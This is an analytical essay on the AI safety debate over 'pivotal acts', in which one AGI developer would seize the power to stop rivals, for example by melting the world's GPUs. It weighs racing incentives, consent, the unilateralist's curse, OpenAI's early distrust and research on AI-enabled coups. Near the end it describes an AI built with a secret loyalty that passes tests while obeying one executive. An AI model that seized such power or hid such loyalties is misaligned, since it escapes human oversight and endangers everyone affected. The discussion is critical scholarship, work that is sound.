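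He accepted the first two steps, except that he wanted the second to say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". The change matters because the original wording implies that only the first group can stop the others. If other people can stop them too, the third step doesn't follow.

Critch thought a developer could enlist those other people before it had an AGI. The developer would probably create other surprising capabilities along the way, and could demonstrate them to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who had not believed such things were possible or worrying. The outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch wanted technology companies to do part of the job rather than leave it all to governments, and denied only that one company had to do all the work and make all the decisions.

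Critch called the three-step argument fallacious, but a reader of his post thought the argument's supporters were simply more pessimistic than he was about persuading global institutions to act. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. The reader seems right. The argument as Critch states it has a gap, but its supporters can fill it by adding the premise that nobody else will act in time. Whether that premise is true depends on what governments will do.

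Another reader asked why Critch had accepted the second step. The reader argued that the leading project could use its safe AGI to develop vaccines and other defences, and could promise to shut down any AI that actually tried to harm many people. This would break far fewer norms than shutting down every project in advance. But the reader later saw a major limitation in this argument, that careful developers spend time on safety, so less careful ones might overtake them.

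Critch himself was not against destroying hardware. He distinguished two ideas:

- **Idea A:** humanity should develop the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely.
- **Idea B:** AGI developers should be the ones planning to build those means.

He supported Idea A and suggested using non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He thought targeting hardware was much better than using explosives or "brainwashing campaigns", and suspected that this reasoning led well-meaning people to Idea B. He objected to Idea B because of the racing and the fear. He also objected to the act itself, since invading other people's property is threatening even without an AGI that may be deceiving its owners about the invasion's purpose.

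Yudkowsky thought Idea A was "obviously impossible in real life" and said he would change how he spoke of pivotal acts if Critch could bring it about. There is also a difficulty within Critch's own argument. A government that can disable any data centre in the world will frighten other governments, perhaps as much as a company with the same power would frighten its competitors. Idea A avoids racing and fear only if rival countries trust whoever controls the devices, and Critch's first post says little about how to earn that trust. (Whether anyone has the right to use them is a separate question.)

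### Wentworth's demand for a comparison

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that Critch had listed the problems with one strategy without comparing it to the alternative. He wrote that critics who want a pivotal act to involve many governments have to argue either that acting alone is so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that planning to act alone would not lower the chance of extinction much more than planning to act together. He assumed that most critics believed the second, but Critch's post didn't try to show it. Wentworth doubted that anyone could, because governments had not managed even the easier task of banning gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

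Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it. He argued that nobody could build a project capable of such an invasion without causing fear and panic in other laboratories. Wentworth accepted that the intentions would cause problems. But he thought that aiming to act alone made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after counting the reactions of others, and that this outweighed everything else.

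This is a very strong claim. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred, so Wentworth must have given joint action less than a 1% chance of success, and he didn't explain why. The comparison also needs to include the consequences of failure. A failed negotiation loses time but otherwise leaves the world in about as much danger as before, while a failed attempt to seize control of the world's computers could start a war or release an unsafe AGI.

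Wentworth was right that the two strategies need comparing, but other readers doubted that acting alone was easier. One of them asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the team would need an AI that could defeat every military, and it might then have to govern. This reader thought such an AI might be nearly as hard to make safe as a fully aligned one, which would defeat the purpose of choosing a limited task. Another participant suggested propaganda, or machines that destroy GPUs and are very hard to eradicate, but admitted that neither was realistic.

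An engineer who works on hardware and software systems made the most detailed case that a pivotal act would be neither quick nor secret. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had one known target and probably two governments behind it, yet by the engineer's estimate it destroyed perhaps 10% of the machines. A pivotal act would have to stop every rival. The engineer argued that microscopic robots would need new factories, and that the first designs would fail and need rebuilding. Even standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, or a year or more during the chip shortage. Technicians would boast about the project, and competitors would notice an enormous, unexplained factory.

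The engineer did not deny that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world. Another reader pointed out that living things already build copies of themselves from simple ingredients, so a clever enough design might not need elaborate factories. The engineer replied that somebody would still have to make the first copy. If that takes many months, the fear and racing Critch describes have time to do harm, and Wentworth can't treat them as minor.

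A more conciliatory comment on *Pivotal Act Intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need politics, and someone who already ruled the world wouldn't need the technology. Since neither case is plausible, any realistic strategy needs some of both, and a group with less of one needs more of the other. Critch welcomed this as an improvement on the either-or way people had been arguing.

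### Acts, outcomes and processes

In June, Critch distinguished two ways to reach a pivotal *outcome*, a changed state of the world that makes humanity safer. In a pivotal *act*, a single person, institution or AI system brings about the outcome, whereas in a pivotal *process* many institutions each bring about a part of it.

Critch's example of an outcome was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on everyone else, it would be a pivotal act. But several countries and companies could divide up the work, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. The idea still needed many more details, so Critch asked readers to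 assume for the sake of argument that the result would make humanity safe.

Critch thought a process would be safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and in some ways easier because it doesn't constantly alarm everyone else. It also doesn't require a laboratory full of people who think like "villains". He took that word from Wentworth, who advises people to think of themselves as villains because those who try to be heroes often copy fictional heroes' foolish decisions. Critch admitted that a process involves very difficult coordination problems, and he did not predict that humanity would solve them.

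Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the "world global dictatorship" that operates the emitters, and how it would monitor every computer. He also asked what it would do to countries that refused, whether it would kill their leaders with AI drones, and whether it would stay friendly to its own citizens. "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary," he wrote. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less scary only because it was vague, and that nobody could tell whether it was actually less scary until Critch made it specific.

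Yudkowsky was right that dividing the immune system's work among several governments doesn't remove the coercion, because the system would still have to watch computers everywhere and disable some of them against their owners' wishes. But calling this a "dictatorship" assumes too much, because countries can give inspectors limited powers by agreement. He also didn't answer Critch's point about how the system gets built. Even if the finished system is equally coercive, a company preparing a surprise attack and governments negotiating in the open affect everyone else differently in the meantime.

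That advantage matters only if a process can reach a safe outcome. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* noted that the two methods may produce different outcomes. An AGI could in principle destroy all the hardware that others might use to build an AGI, and it is clear why the world would then be safe from them. The commenter could not think of an equally concrete outcome that many separate institutions could plausibly achieve.

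The immune system ran into practical trouble as soon as readers examined it. The same engineer suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice be an explosive warhead, so the network would amount to a set of missiles. If its operators in the United States believed that a rogue AI was running in China, would they fire one into China? Another participant saw a problem with every kind of detector:

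- An imprecise detector that acts quickly shuts down innocent computers.
- An imprecise detector that acts reluctantly lets a rogue AI go unnoticed.
- A precise detector that nobody updates has to recognise kinds of AI that didn't exist when its designers finished it.
- A precise detector with regular updates gives an AI more to attack, including the people who write the updates.

The engineer thought that isolating the central computer and having people review its alerts could protect much of such a system from hacking, but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any recognisable behaviour. So the example illustrates what Critch meant by a pivotal process but does not show that one can work.

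Bensinger objected to the word "safer". He argued that a project that adds committees and approvals becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but if it loses time, a careless project may cause one instead. He compared this to American regulators blocking tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which prevented any harm from bad tests but allowed far more harm from the lack of testing. He wanted AI research in general to slow down, but not a careful project that was already building and aligning its AGI.

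### A race between two developers

Whether a shutdown plan makes rivals race depends on what they stand to gain or lose. *Claim*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, models this as a game between two equally capable developers. A version with invented numbers shows how the game works.

Two developers each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. If neither builds an AGI, both score 0. Each AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which gives both developers −100. A developer scores 20 if it builds the first safe AGI, and 10 if the other developer does.

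Suppose first that whoever builds a safe AGI will use it to shut the other developer down. Then only the first AGI matters, and the risk is 20% whether one developer races or both do. A developer that races alone has an 80% chance of scoring 20 and a 20% chance of scoring −100, for an average of −4. The developer that stays out averages −12. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so a safe AGI is worth 15 to each on average, and each averages −8 overall.

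If neither of two racing developers will shut the other down, both build AGIs, and both AGIs must be safe to avoid catastrophe. Each has an 80% chance of being safe, so the chance that both are is 64%. The risk of catastrophe therefore rises to 36%, and each developer's expected payoff is −26.4.

| One developer's choice | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −12 |
| Race, winner shuts down the other | −4 | −8 |
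| Race, no shutdown | −4 | −26.4 |

With no shutdown plan, holding back is better whatever the other developer does, so neither races. With a plan, holding back is still better if the other holds back, but racing is better if the other races, because joining the race no longer adds to the danger and gives the developer an even chance of winning. Each should therefore race if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to race. A credible plan can thus lead developers to race, as Critch predicted.

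In the AGI game, two developers who trust each other enough can both hold back, even if the game includes shutdown plans. This makes it different from a prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, illustrates that model with nuclear weapons that cost 1 to build and let a country take 2 from an unarmed opponent, so arming is the better choice whatever the opponent does.

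The forum comment reaches the same conclusions about which choices are stable, except for one technical claim. The commenter, who admitted to not having checked the results carefully, wrote that holding back together is never a trembling-hand equilibrium, meaning one that survives a small chance of mistakes. That is wrong whenever racing alone is strictly worse than not racing, as it is here, because a slight chance that one developer will race by mistake gives the other no reason to race.

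With these scores, both developers race even without shutdown plans if each AGI has less than about a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Between about 4% and 17%, both race if the winner will shut down the loser; otherwise, one races and the other stays out. Above 17%, the results are like those in the table.

The same numbers also support Wentworth's position. If both developers are going to race anyway, a shutdown plan reduces the risk from 36% to 20%. If both would otherwise have held back and the plan causes them to race, it raises the risk from zero to 20%. Judging the harm of planning therefore requires knowing what rivals would do if nobody had a plan.

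The developers' choices depend heavily on how much they fear each other. Suppose a developer expects to live under a tyrant if its rival wins, and scores that outcome at −50 instead of 10. With shutdown plans in place, it should now race if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that the rival will race. It would also race if the rival was racing without a shutdown plan.

Fear also makes a developer more willing to cut corners. Racing raises the risk if it forces both sides to skimp on safety. Joining a rival's race stops being worthwhile once it raises the risk above about 23% with the original scores, or about 53% with the score of −50. This matches how Critch thought desperation would work, but the figures come from invented scores and don't measure anything about real companies.

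### How OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk, with whom he later co-founded OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A year later Musk complained of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said Musk worried that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

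In a February 2016 email published by OpenAI (2024), Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He therefore wanted OpenAI to redouble its efforts, hire the best people in the world and work with great urgency. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) likewise describes the wish to develop AGI before Google as a major reason for founding OpenAI.

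None of this shows that DeepMind planned to destroy anyone's hardware. Windows Central reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in which Hassabis meant to build AGI first and then use Google's lead to work on safety. Kokotajlo thought the plan collapsed because Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared that Hassabis would become a dictator. If he was right, even a plan to get ahead and be careful produced a rival, and an openly hostile plan would presumably alarm people more.

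The founders soon had the same suspicion of each other. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure of the company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said he didn't want such control, but after negotiating with him they no longer believed him. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI published its account while Musk was suing it, so its description of his motives is hardly neutral, but the emails show the distrust existed at the time.

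This history supports Critch's claim that fear of another group's control makes people compete. It also supports a reader's doubt that pivotal-act plans would make much difference, because developers already had more than enough reasons to race. By May 2026, Axios described an arms race for market share and government contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that governments would race because falling months behind could mean "being permanently left behind". A shutdown plan would add to these pressures, but nobody has shown by how much.

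### Acting only if the chance arises

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with many readers in the rationalist community, proposed a compromise. He agreed that nobody should found an AI company in order to commit a pivotal act. But he reasoned that if a group unexpectedly becomes able to stop all competing projects, it can infer that AI has advanced very fast, that others are probably close behind, and that regulation has failed, since it didn't stop this group. He thought a well-meaning group in that position should perhaps act, and he wanted this to become an accepted norm.

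He doubted that the norm would speed up the race, because people who want to seize power can do so whatever the norm is, and well-meaning developers should be equally happy for any other well-meaning developer to win. He would be right in the two-developer game if each developer valued the other's safe AGI as highly as its own, since neither would gain anything by joining the race. One commenter suggested bringing this about through a contract in which developers would agree to stop if whoever built the first AGI asked them to, and the winner would promise to treat the others well. Force would then be necessary only against those who refused to sign.

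OpenAI's history suggests that well-meaning people don't readily recognize each other's good intentions. Alexander also asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased when judging whether their own AI was safe enough to act. There is one, because even if several teams make honest but imperfect estimates, the first to act will tend to be the one that most overestimated its AI's safety.

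Bensinger worried that a team without a plan would have to make one at the last minute. He thought disaster would be much less likely if people had spent decades thinking the act through. This is a problem for Alexander's compromise, which avoids alarming rivals by leaving the most dangerous decision to people who haven't prepared for it.

Someone who commented late on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought a team's intentions hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would talk its developers out of acting alone if that was a bad idea, or into it if it was a good one. Rivals could foresee this, the commenter reasoned, so the team's earlier attitude should not affect whether those rivals race. The argument holds only if rivals expect the AGI to be aligned, and the frightened competitors Critch describes expect a team trying to save the world to destroy it by mistake.

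## The objection that no private group may take such power

Christiano would have objected even if the team had built an aligned AGI without frightening anyone beforehand, then destroyed the world's GPUs and nothing else. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts give an AI lab overwhelming hard power, which the lab then uses for a fairly limited policy such as restricting powerful computers. But a lab that can impose one policy on every government can impose others too. It could "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", and existing states would be correct to see it as a threat to their existence.

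Christiano thought only someone extremely confident about the politics should prefer this route to ordinary policy influence, especially when building such a powerful AI carries an overwhelming risk of destroying the world. He allowed that someone who knew much more about government than he did might have earned such confidence, but he didn't think Yudkowsky had. He also thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, how effectively governments would respond, and "how toxic this kind of plan is".

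He gave most of his disagreements without argument and didn't explain "toxic". He may have meant that the plan damages relations with everyone who hears of it, which is close to Critch's complaint about racing and fear, or that it would be wrong even if nobody heard of it. In his other two points, he predicts that the plan will fail. These predictions are in slight tension with his worry about a new world order, since a lab that governments stop can't dictate anything. He could still hold both concerns, because a failed attempt could start a war and a successful one would leave a company in charge of the world.

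### How a limited act turns into rule

Yudkowsky conceded much of this in an exchange on LessWrong with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk. Yudkowsky had said that melting the GPU farms would count as pivotal if the nanomachines also stopped anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development would then stop "indefinitely pending an unlock". The added condition fills a gap in the original example, which left the chip factories running. It also turns one act of destruction into a standing ban, and somebody has to enforce the ban and decide when to lift it.

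Dai asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government or a coalition of governments to back the team. Without such backing, Dai thought, the nearest authority would arrest the team as soon as it acted, seize the AGI and force the team to use it for other goals. Yudkowsky answered that the example was unrealistic, for his usual reasons, but added that if an AI could safely send such machines all over the Earth, it probably wouldn't be much harder to have them melt other things, or to show that they could. An army that might lose its tanks this way would hesitate to arrest the team. This is Christiano's point about hard power, which Yudkowsky used here to explain how the team might survive.

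The team therefore either becomes stronger than every government or loses its AGI, and the power that comes with it, to the first state to take it. If it keeps the AGI, it can't safely give up its position, because the governments whose property it destroyed would retaliate and the factories would start up again. Even if its members sincerely wanted to retire, they might have to stay in charge for as long as AGI remained dangerous.

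Enforcing the ban would also require them to make more and more decisions. Readers of the exchange pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and that chip designers would learn how the nanomachines recognise their targets and design an AI chip that fools them. A limit on the power of any one computer would miss projects that spread their work over thousands of small ones, as SETI@home did with volunteers' home computers. A wider ban would catch more of these projects but would also destroy computers that people need to run supply chains and do their jobs. One participant replied that a team with this much power could make whatever further moves it needed "to keep the table flipped". That is probably true, but the team would then be doing the work of a government, because it would have to keep deciding how much of the economy to sacrifice for safety.

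Yudkowsky said he didn't see how anyone could realistically get into this position, even if somebody solved alignment. His best suggestions were that Demis Hassabis might suddenly make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore or form an isolated team inside DeepMind. He didn't expect the owners of the big AI labs, or the governments they operate under, to knowingly go along with any deliberate pivotal act. He called this a further "sociological problem" that looked much less impossible than alignment, but he didn't know how to solve it.

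Dai doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger governments would be very tempted to seize the AGI and its team, and Singapore would face heavy legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed a great deal of other people's property without their consent. Another reader thought that threatening Singapore would be less attractive if its ally could find and melt any object on Earth, though that again protects the act by making the group behind it more dangerous.

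Dai also said he had not realised that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had a large political component, and suggested saying so on the Arbital page. He feared that somebody might miraculously solve alignment and the plan would still fail because nobody had worked on the easier political problem. MIRI's 2017 strategy did require trustworthy command of the project, but requiring this does not show how to achieve it. The argument for a pivotal act is that somebody must stop everyone else. If no one who tried could keep control of the AGI afterwards, the argument shows only that a group able to do so would be useful.

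Some pivotal acts avoid part of this difficulty. When a reader called the whole approach a superintelligent weapon system and a "global AI-assisted coup", a defender answered that the acts he usually had in mind involved no physical interference with anyone. The developers would use an AGI to emulate human brains, and the emulated people would then build an AI that acts on what humanity would want after careful reflection. That AI would try to persuade the world, without manipulation, to step back from danger. He granted that the emulated people or their AI would have to intervene if somebody was about to destroy the world first, so they would still need enough power to use force as a last resort.

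### What "legitimate" means

In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Critch originally contrasted a lab's use of force with "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A reader objected that the word "legitimate" was unclear, and gave the example of someone who developed a COVID test in 2020. That person might have been told that the test didn't work, that it had bad side effects, that American regulators hadn't approved it, or that their boss wouldn't allow it. The reader argued that each of these claims is clear and checkable, but that calling the test "not legitimate" blends them together, as if each implied the others. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback on the post and changed the phrase to refer to regulatory efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors".

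People who call a pivotal act illegitimate may mean that it breaks the law, that those affected never agreed to it, or that the group may be wrong about what it is doing. These faults can occur separately. For example, a parliament could legalise destroying chips without the agreement of people abroad, and most of humanity could vote for a plan that mistakenly killed them.

Of these complaints, Critch developed the one about law and property most. He followed his posts on pivotal acts with a series of essays called "Boundaries". In the first part, released as a recording that July (LessWrong Curated Podcast, 2022), he described boundaries as a concept missing from the foundations of game theory and bargaining theory. In the second, he applied the idea to effective altruists and rationalists, who he thought tended to ignore the boundaries of social systems. He defined a person's job as the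 affairs that others consider that person responsible for handling. Effective altruism had encouraged people to extend their jobs to neglected problems anywhere in the world, and Critch thought this often did good. But he also thought the habit could go too far, and he gave pivotal acts as one example because carrying one out would cross a great many boundaries.

Critch thought the same idea explained why people who joined AI companies to make them more ambitious about saving the world often ended up frustrated. Their employers may have felt that making the whole world safe was not the companies' job. He had found it easier to persuade people to play a part in a pivotal process. One reader's simpler explanation was that taking the danger seriously would ruin the companies' business. Another reader predicted that nothing Critch wrote would convince him that boundaries were especially important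 for thinking about pivotal acts.

That second reader had a point. Few would blame a neighbour who broke down a door to put out a fire, and if a pivotal act really were the only way to prevent extinction, property rights in computer chips would be a poor reason to forbid it. But experts dispute whether AGI is about to kill everyone, whereas anyone can see the smoke from a fire. A team that melted the world's GPUs would also have to stay in control afterwards, while the neighbour goes home.

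Consent raises a harder problem, because nobody can get the agreement of eight billion people. Ordinary regulation binds people who voted against it too. The reader who spoke of a coup wanted people to try hard for an agreement, and to consider less consensual options only if that failed. The defender asked how anyone would know that it had failed, since by the time they were sure it would probably be too late. (By then he no longer favoured AI-enabled pivotal acts himself and preferred international agreements.)

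The companies racing to build AGI haven't asked for humanity's consent either, and if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, they are already exposing everyone to a risk of death. This weakens the complaint against somebody who would stop those companies, but it doesn't give that person the right to rule afterwards. The lack of consent also counts against the group's own AGI, which exposes everyone to the same kind of risk until it works.

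### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning group may also be wrong, and the danger grows with the number of groups able to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined several agents who want only the common good and can each take some action that affects everybody. Each agent independently estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one agent mistakenly estimates its value as positive.

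Let *p* be the chance that any one agent wrongly judges the harmful action to be good. The chance that all *n* agents refrain is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each group has a 5% chance of error, the harmful act happens 5% of the time with one group, about 23% with five, and about 40% with ten, although no group has become less careful. In an example from the paper, the agents' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the action is −1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial, and with four agents the harmful action is about as likely as not.

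The effect resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the goods' value. Sensible bidders correct for this by bidding less, and agents who share the power to act can correct for it by demanding more evidence. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an agent's estimate of an action's value should be before it acts, for a case in which the values of possible actions vary as widely as the agents' errors about them. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four for at least one standard deviation.

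Their example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat comes closest to a pivotal act. In 1939 Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He reasoned much as supporters of pivotal acts do, that someone worse would get the technology first. He later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. Bostrom and colleagues left open whether his decision to speak did harm on balance.

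The critics made little use of this argument in their 2022 posts. Critch didn't name the curse in *Pivotal Act Intentions*, and neither did Christiano when he objected to giving a lab overwhelming hard power. The argument fits their case well, since Yudkowsky expected about five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

But these numbers depend on the groups making independent errors. AI developers hire from the same circles and read the same arguments, so one mistaken belief might mislead all of them. In the extreme case where either every group makes the mistake or none does, the chance of a harmful act stays at 5% however many groups there are. In that case, though, a group would also learn nothing by asking the others for their opinion.

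A more serious limit is that the curse applies only to harmful actions. When an action is beneficial, having many people who can take it helps, because somebody will take it even if the others are too cautious. Yudkowsky believed that everyone would die if nobody performed a pivotal act, and on that view a pivotal act is beneficial if it has any reasonable chance of working.

The model compares acting with doing nothing, so the danger of doing nothing matters too. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the most that Soares would accept in an AGI he called "safe". The act is worth attempting only if waiting has a more than 50% chance of ending in an equally bad catastrophe. If the real risk of waiting is 90%, the curse is no reason to hold back, but if it is 20%, the act would be a terrible mistake. The curse therefore can't refute Yudkowsky's argument, but it gives anyone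 who believes the argument a reason to distrust that belief, because the people who act on it will tend to be those who most overestimate the danger of waiting.

Bostrom and colleagues also described the reverse problem, in which any one participant can block a good plan. Their examples include the veto in the United Nations Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. By the same formula, if ten countries all have to approve a beneficial agreement and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the agreement fails about 40% of the time. Critch's argument in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* for spreading the work over many institutions is a good reason to involve them, but not to give each one a veto.

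Bostrom and colleagues considered several ways to decide that fall between letting any one agent act and letting any one agent veto. The agents could hold a majority vote, or each could imagine how such a vote would go. Letting the tallest person decide also works surprisingly well in their model, because one randomly chosen judge is no more biased towards action than any other. But if only the agents able to act may vote, two out of three could approve an action that affects millions of other people, almost all of them opposed. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be morally better to count those millions. A vote that included them would start to look like a requirement of consent rather than only a remedy for mistakes.

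They also suggested deferring to existing laws and customs. That works badly where no international law applies, because the country most in favor of an action will permit it, and the same problem then arises among countries rather than individuals. A pact between Hassabis and Singapore would have this flaw. Scientists have managed without law at least once. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they kept to this until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

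Historical examples make it harder to argue that people should conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admitted it was "not at all clear" that following their principle would have improved history. They said people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, such as the landowner who started a plague of rabbits in Australia by releasing a dozen or two in 1859. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a rebuttal, builds on their admission about history. Ellsberg's case also differs from that of a team with an AGI, because he gave the public information and left them to decide what to do about the war, whereas a pivotal act takes the decision away from them.

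### Soares on leaving no fingerprints

Soares answered the charge most directly in October 2022. When he said that some people would probably have to perform a pivotal act, others asked him whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. Some asked the same about building an aligned AGI. He agreed that a healthy worldwide collaboration would be better. But he thought none existed, and that design by committee would go badly anyway, so the task would fall to whoever happened to be able to prevent the catastrophe.

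He also agreed that no small group should decide what the future looks like. He wanted the developers to end the immediate danger first, and only then hand the larger questions to some process that left room for moral growth. He did not want them to lock in their own values or those of present-day humanity, and he asked readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for all time 2,000 years ago. He opposed holding one binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future, since that would freeze today's opinions too.

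He was fairly confident that the second stage would go well, because once nobody could destroy the world tomorrow, people could take as long as they liked to think. He said alignment researchers had already worked on how to pass the decision on, and all the serious ones he knew wanted to do so. He also argued that solving alignment would take unusual competence and sanity, and that people with those qualities would be more likely to see why they should give the power away.

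This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a few programmers will impose their tastes on the universe, but it does much less to address the fear of being ruled by them in the meantime. During the first stage the group still has to police the world's computers, and the essay sets no date for the handover, provides no test of whether the danger has passed, and gives no one the authority to insist on the handover. "Choose not to rush" is sensible advice for someone drafting a constitution, but a group that never meant to give up power could use it to justify staying.

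His argument from competence is even weaker. Solving alignment takes technical skill, and many technically gifted people have wanted power. Even if every alignment researcher were as selfless as Soares believed, someone else might give the orders. OpenAI's founders included people who cared a great deal about safety, and within two years some of them feared that another founder would take sole control of AGI.

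Leaving the future open is also a moral choice, and not everyone would make it. A commenter who endorsed the essay still found it very hard to accept that a future free to choose its own values is also free to permit torture. Anyone with the power to stabilise the world has something like a button that would abolish suffering forever but permanently lock in their own opinions about what makes life good, and by Soares's argument they should not press it.

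### Kosoy's public commitments

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of learning, agreed with the critics that the plan looked hostile and might provoke others to strike first. But she thought they usually assumed a gradual takeoff with many strong actors, and so were comparing plans for different situations. She asked what a cooperative project could do if takeoff was sudden, nobody could organise a multinational effort, and one group was able to build an aligned AI alone.

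Her answer was a list of promises that the group should make to everyone. She considered the first the most important by far:

- The group would never give anyone a predictable reason to regret having supported it, or having failed to oppose it.
- On Earth it would obey international law, and local law where the two agreed. It could hand out cures for diseases and lobby for reforms.
- It would build colonies in space, invite most people to move there, and compensate any economy that suffered from their leaving.
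- It would stay out of international conflicts and supply no side with weapons, unless this was absolutely necessary to prevent massive violations of human rights.
- It would use superhuman powers of persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions, and never against the interests of the listener.

The promise to obey the law had two exceptions. The group could offer a place in the colonies to prisoners who faced execution or treatment that violated international rules, and their home country could then exile them permanently. It could also break any law if absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe at least as bad as a nuclear war. For example, it could sabotage a lab that was about to build an AI that would kill millions, if it could neither persuade the lab to stop nor get the authorities to act in time.

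A reader noticed that the first promise protected supporters and bystanders who didn't oppose the group, but didn't rule out punishing people who failed to help. With two such projects under way, a bystander wouldn't know which one to fear. Kosoy said she had never imagined such punishment and agreed that the group should promise to make no threats. Another reader asked who would judge a listener's interests. An AI might persuade a North Korean soldier to defect and take the poor jobs that most migrants get, or to stay loyal and raise children in North Korea. Which argument the last promise permits is unclear.

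Other readers pointed out that a pivotal act is supposed to need the least advanced AI possible, whereas this plan needs one that understands the promises and can find good plans that keep them. Kosoy accepted this but suspected that a full superintelligence would be easier to align than a deliberately restricted one.

The longest disagreement was about the exception for catastrophes. A critic asked what evidence could show that the world was headed for a sudden takeoff before a group took drastic action, and recalled that John von Neumann had used game theory to argue for a preemptive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. Somebody might convince themselves that a nuclear war, which would probably kill fewer than a billion people, was justified to prevent superhuman AI. Kosoy replied that the group needed to know that its AI was aligned, not what kind of takeoff it faced. To establish alignment,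 she wanted a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions researchers had tested.

That would reduce the danger from the AI but not from the people who command it. Under Kosoy's rules, the group itself decides when a catastrophe is close enough to justify breaking the law, so the exception brings back the unilateralist's curse. No one could enforce the promises against a group that was stronger than every government. Still, they improve on the plain GPU example, under which the rest of the world has no idea what the group will do next. One reader thought MIRI had made a big mistake by discussing pivotal acts without saying that the people who performed them should even try to follow the law. Publishing such promises early would at least give a group's staff and neighbours a standard to hold it to while it was still weak enough to stop.

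### Research on AI-enabled coups

By 2025 researchers were studying small groups with powerful AI as a danger, whether or not anyone in the group was trying to save the world. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson points out that people who want to rule have always needed soldiers to fight and workers to keep the economy going, and both can refuse. If AI systems can do these jobs, a small group no longer needs their help.

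Davidson described three ways this might happen. Plotters could use AI to subvert an existing army, elected leaders could use it to dismantle the checks on their power, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces. The last is very close to what the GPU example requires, and Davidson's description applies whatever the group's motives. Christiano had relied on governments to respond strongly and effectively to a lab that tried to take over. Davidson's work gives a reason to be less sure that they would, because a government depends on people to defend it, while the lab might not need people to carry out a takeover.

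Davidson also warned that someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI during its development, so that it served one person while appearing to serve everyone. Such an AI might keep all of Kosoy's promises in every test and still obey a single executive when it mattered. Outsiders would have a better chance of catching this if AI companies were open about their work, and Davidson counted transparency among the factors that affect the risk. But MIRI's plan called for strict secrecy to keep AGI away from careless builders, and that secrecy would also prevent the public from checking whom the AGI obeyed.

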